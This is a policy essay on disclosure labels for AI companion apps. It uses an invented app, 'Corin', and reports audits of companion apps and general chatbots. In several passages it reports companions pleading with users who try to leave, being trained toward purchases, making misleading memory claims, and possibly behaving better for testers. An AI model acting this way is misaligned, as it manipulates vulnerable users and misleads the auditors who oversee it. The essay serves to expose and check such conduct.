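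A duty of care could stop a companion from pleading with a child, whereas a label could only inform parents of the pleading. But a duty limited to minors would give adults no information about the companions they pay for. The two could also work together, since a court could compare what a company promised on its label about crises with what its chatbot did in one. Knowing this, some companies would write their labels as vaguely as the rules allowed.

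### Would anyone read it?

ITIF is just as critical of warning labels. It says that most users ignore them, children often do not understand them, and people will dismiss chatbot warnings without reading them, as they do cookie banners.

That is a strong argument against the notices most chatbot bills require, in which the chatbot tells users that they are talking to an AI or have been talking for a long time. In the British campaign experiment, the AI notice had almost no effect, but a notice of the chatbot's purpose and instructions roughly halved its persuasive effect, so a label's content matters. ITIF itself wants chatbots to label paid content and encourages the industry to agree on standards for disclosing emotional dependency.

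A label can also help people who never read it, because reviewers, journalists, app stores and attorneys general can compare it with the product. One careful reader who catches a false statement may protect thousands of users. This only works if the label's statements are testable.

### A sample label

Corin is an invented companion app whose character, a lonely lighthouse keeper, falls in love with the user over several weeks. Apple's age rating would show buyers that the app is for adults and comes under "Dating and Relationships". A fuller label might look like this.

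| Field | What the label states | Best way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended relationship | Romantic partner, for adults only | Maker's declaration |
| Claims to feelings | Corin says he loves and misses you. He is software, and we designed him to say this. | Test chats |
| Memory | Keeps up to 300 facts about you until you delete them. When full, it drops the oldest. | Internal records |
| Unprompted messages | Up to two a day, none between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. | Test accounts |
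| When you leave | Says goodbye once and does not ask you to stay | Test chats |
| In a crisis | Stops role-playing and gives you a crisis line's number. No person reads the chat. | Test chats and internal records |
| What earns us money | Subscriptions and gifts you buy for Corin. We train him on replies that came before a purchase. | Internal records |
| Date and version tested | November 9, 2026, version 4.1 | Maker's declaration and internal records |

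The label avoids words such as "safe" and "manipulative" because the maker and its critics would not agree on them. It also avoids the mistake of the game label "Includes Random Items", which describes only the harmless part of a loot box. The equivalent here would be "Uses purchase data to improve your experience". Few readers would learn from that wording that the app trains Corin to sell.

Eight fields are probably too many for an app store's main page, since parents in the Federal Trade Commission's DVD test remembered the rating far better than the reasons for it. The store could show the fields for relationship, unprompted messages and source of income, and put the other five one tap away.

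### Declarations, tests and records

A company can state the companion's intended relationship with the user, its prices and its version number on the label. Outsiders can check some of these statements against the company's advertising. If the company labeled Corin a writing tutor but advertised him as a boyfriend, anyone with a phone could report the mismatch.

Testers can observe what the companion says and when it sends messages. Rauh and colleagues followed a script on each of the five apps they studied, then stopped using the app and recorded its notifications after 4 and 25 hours. Linky sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and did not make clear whether each came from a person or an AI character. A tester could check a label field such as "up to two notifications a day" in the same way, with little more than a phone and some time.

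The same researchers told each app that they were about to unsubscribe and delete it. Replika asked what was making the user want to cancel "our chats", and Linky asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu described the character walking away, while Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. A tester can therefore check this field, although one message per app is too few to establish how each usually responds. The replies also show that companies have either made different choices about this field or left it to chance.

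Some statements on a label can be checked only against the company's internal records. A tester might notice that Corin is especially tender just before offering a gift for sale, but could not tell whether the company had trained him to do it. Meta's purpose became known through leaked documents which, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, showed the company training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

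A label's claims about memory also need internal checks, because even an honest maker can be wrong. The developers of Lita, the Japanese office companion, believed that its memory grew stronger with repetition until their audit of the code showed otherwise, so a label based on that belief would have been false.

Outsiders rarely get such records. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that researchers can study much of social media by collecting public posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, also warns against relying on companies' goodwill. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed a tool that researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram in 2024.

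Belli prefers the model of European food law, in which the law defines "safe" and public authorities take samples. Auditors for a voluntary label would lack that power unless member companies signed a contract giving them access that the companies could not withdraw after a bad result. Food is also easier to sample than an AI companion, because jars of jam from the same batch are much alike.

### What companies state and what their products do

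In their audit of five companion apps, Rauh and colleagues recorded 87 cases in which the apps informed users badly. They judged the information false in seven cases and misleading in 18, including claims that characters had "infinite" memory. In the other 62, the information was unclear, missing or late. Paradot, for example, told a user that it was creating memories, then showed a sales pitch when the user tried to look at them.

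These counts depend on the researchers' judgment and cover only the first stages of use. Still, cases of unclear, missing or late information outnumbered false and misleading statements by more than two to one. A standard label could prevent many omissions by including fields that the company must fill in. It would do less about the claim of infinite memory, because a company could copy that claim onto the label.

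General chatbots have shown a clearer gap between policy and behaviour. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports an audit of age policies at ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, except that Google allowed them to use Gemini through accounts supervised by a parent. The researchers ran 720 test conversations without logging in, posing as children aged 5 to 11. They wrote things like "i am in the 2nd grade", asked the chatbot to guess their age, and then asked for a short poem about dogs to see whether it would still answer.

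When the test user had stated an age, birthday or school grade, the chatbots gave an age under 13 in at least 93% of their guesses. None blocked the user. In two of the 720 conversations, the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult nearby or talking to one about big questions. The companies might reply that a guess in one conversation does not mean they know a child is using the service. A parent who had read the policy would probably still expect "i am 9 years old" to have some effect.

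An audit can also test one product against its maker's promises. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026. The mode reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. It also kept talking like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, although OpenAI's rules for users under 18 were supposed to prevent this.

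OpenAI said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The institute takes money from philanthropists and from industry, including some companies whose products it rates, and says funders have no say over its results. Running the same prompts before and after the launch was a good way to find out what the new mode changed. This method would suit a companion label well, because the label would otherwise rely on the maker to say which updates matter.

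### What a thousand clean chats prove

Suppose a tester says goodbye to Corin in 1,000 independent chats, and he never asks the tester to stay. If the true probability that he asks is *p* in each chat, the chance of seeing this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that Corin asks the tester to stay in less than about 0.3% of such chats.

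Even a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million chats, which a popular companion may have in a short time. The test only sets an upper limit, so the true number could also be zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million chats, Corin would still get through the test with no failures more than a third of the time.

A small failure rate also adds up for a single user. At 0.3%, someone who said goodbye to Corin every evening would have about a two-in-three chance of hearing at least one plea to stay within a year. The label "does not ask you to stay" would then be wrong for most of his regular users, even though he had passed the test.

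After *n* clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*, so a tester would need about 300,000 clean chats to bring the limit down to one failure in 100,000. Automated testers could manage that for a simple question, such as whether the reply contains a plea. It would be much harder if people had to read every reply and judge whether it suited someone in distress.

The tests also have to cover the situation the label describes. If only five of the 1,000 chats involved a suicidal user, the chatbot could respond well in all five and still have a failure rate as high as 45% in such chats. The tester would need 1,000 crisis chats to make the stronger claim about crises. The Youth AI Safety Institute sets a pass mark of 95% for the harms it considers most severe, so a chatbot could fail one test in twenty and still pass. Its prompts may be harder than ordinary conversations,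 though, so the chatbot may fail real teenagers less often than that.

### Why test chats differ from real ones

The calculation is valid only if the test chats resemble real ones. Repeating the same goodbye a thousand times would mostly test how the companion responds to that one wording. Some real users leave without saying goodbye, and others say it while angry or drunk, in Spanish, or in the middle of an argument.

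Companions may also treat new and long-term users differently. Corin has no history with a tester to draw on after ten minutes, but after six months with a user, his memory includes the death of the user's mother and the fact that evenings are the worst time. A plea based on those facts would be far more powerful than any the tester saw.

An account's history can affect whether a safety feature works. When testers of ChatGPT for Teens explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Testers would need both new and old accounts to find that alerts can work but may not come when a teenager mentions suicide in their first week.

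A tester could run accounts for months, using each as a different kind of user would. The Youth AI Safety Institute already has human experts hold longer, adversarial conversations, and it plans to turn this work into repeatable automated tests. The maker should not know which accounts belong to testers, or it could give those accounts a better-behaved companion.

Studying real chats would avoid some of these problems but create others. In the study of parents and experts, 11 young people donated 253 conversations, and some took up to 40 minutes to read. People who give their chats to researchers are unlikely to be typical, and they may leave out the ones that embarrass them most. An auditor inside the company could draw a random sample instead, but that sample would include strangers' most private conversations. Software could search it for pleas and report only the count, and people would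 then have to read only a few doubtful cases.

### Updates and user-made characters

Even a perfect test covers only the version tested. If Corin's maker replaces the language model the week after the test, the label may be out of date before most buyers see it. According to the institute, some protections in ChatGPT got worse when OpenAI introduced the teen mode, which the company had presented as a safety improvement.

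A sensible rule would require new tests after a change to the model, the standing instructions, the training reward, the memory or the message schedule, but not after a trivial edit such as a corrected typo. Until those tests were finished, the label could read "changed since last test". Companies may resist giving even this much notice. The terms of service for four of the five companion apps allowed the company to change the terms immediately without telling users.

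On platforms with user-made characters, the label needs two parts. The company controls the memory, notifications, prices and crisis response for every character, so it can describe these once for the whole platform. Each character's creator decides its role, such as girlfriend or wizard, and whether it claims to be in love. The platform could ask for that information on the character creation form and show it on a character card.

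Many creators will fill in the form badly, and a few will lie. Yu and colleagues suggest giving creators templates and warnings to help them avoid characters that encourage secrecy or coercion. These should help careless creators more than malicious ones. Fines would hardly work against an anonymous teenager who has made forty characters, so the platform has to be responsible for limits that no creator can switch off. Testers could then concentrate on the most popular characters and a random sample of the rest.

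### When a false label pays

A company that cares only about money will be honest if the penalty for lying, multiplied by the chance of being caught and punished, exceeds what it gains from the lie. Suppose Corin begs users to stay, though his label says he doesn't, and this brings in an extra $400,000 a year from people who would have cancelled. If the company has a 10% chance of being caught and punished, the penalty must exceed $4 million. A fine of $1 million, the most the American game board can impose, would deter it only if that chance were above 40%.

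Better checking therefore allows a smaller fine. If auditors raised the chance of punishment from 10% to 50%, any penalty above $800,000 would be enough. But someone must also act on the lies that auditors find. Researchers told Apple about games that broke its loot-box rules, and months later Apple had removed none of them, so the developers faced almost no chance of punishment even though they had been caught.

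Losing access to customers can cost far more than a fine, as the publisher of *San Andreas* found when shops stopped selling the game. An app store could put similar pressure on a companion company by removing its app until the company corrected the label. For a first mistake, a warning and a deadline might be fairer, especially if the company had reported the error itself.

Penalties work poorly on a company that expects to close. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing claims that its products had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and is hiring much of its staff. A rating body could require a deposit from members or make the label's obligations pass to anyone who takes over the product. The deposit should rise with revenue. A large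 flat deposit would bring back the problem ProMarket raised, because a startup with $55,000 a month could not afford it.

Penalties cannot deter a company from a mistake it does not know it is making. A company that makes AI companions could therefore be required to search its prompts, memory code and training rewards before signing a label, much as the Federal Trade Commission's order required the makers of *San Andreas* to search their games.

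### The long document behind the label

A short label cannot explain how a companion should respond to a joke about suicide or a request to act jealous. The company could put those details in a longer public document and link to it. OpenAI already publishes a similar document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, introduces the latest version, which is now organised around five values, including honesty and support for people's ability to make their own choices.

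Such documents give testers specific rules to check against. The section on users under 18 in OpenAI's Model Spec bars the model from suggesting "that it has personal feelings" for the user and from claiming consciousness. The Youth AI Safety Institute could therefore compare ChatGPT's replies with OpenAI's standard as well as the institute's own. Corin's maker could publish equally specific rules, for example that he may say he missed the user but never that he suffered because of them.

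A company's published rules describe how it wants its product to behave, which may differ from how the product does behave. According to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. A label saying "follows the Model Spec" would therefore be false on the day of publication, so a label should report test results as well as link to the rules.

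The rules may also be least clear where users most need them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the spec solid overall but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. For a companion, the difficult cases arise in ordinary conversation. Corin clearly should not encourage suicide, but reasonable people disagree about whether he should say "I'll be here when you get back" to someone who has talked to him for five hours.

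OpenAI has also retired much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That may suit a general assistant that needs to use judgment. But people pay for a companion largely because of its style, and a tester would want to know how affectionate, flattering or needy the maker intended it to be.

A model developer's document also cannot cover everything that another company builds on top of the model. OpenAI limits what its models may do, and developers direct their own applications within those limits. If Corin ran on an OpenAI model, users could learn something about those limits from the Spec, but only Corin's maker could explain why he sends a message at nine every evening.
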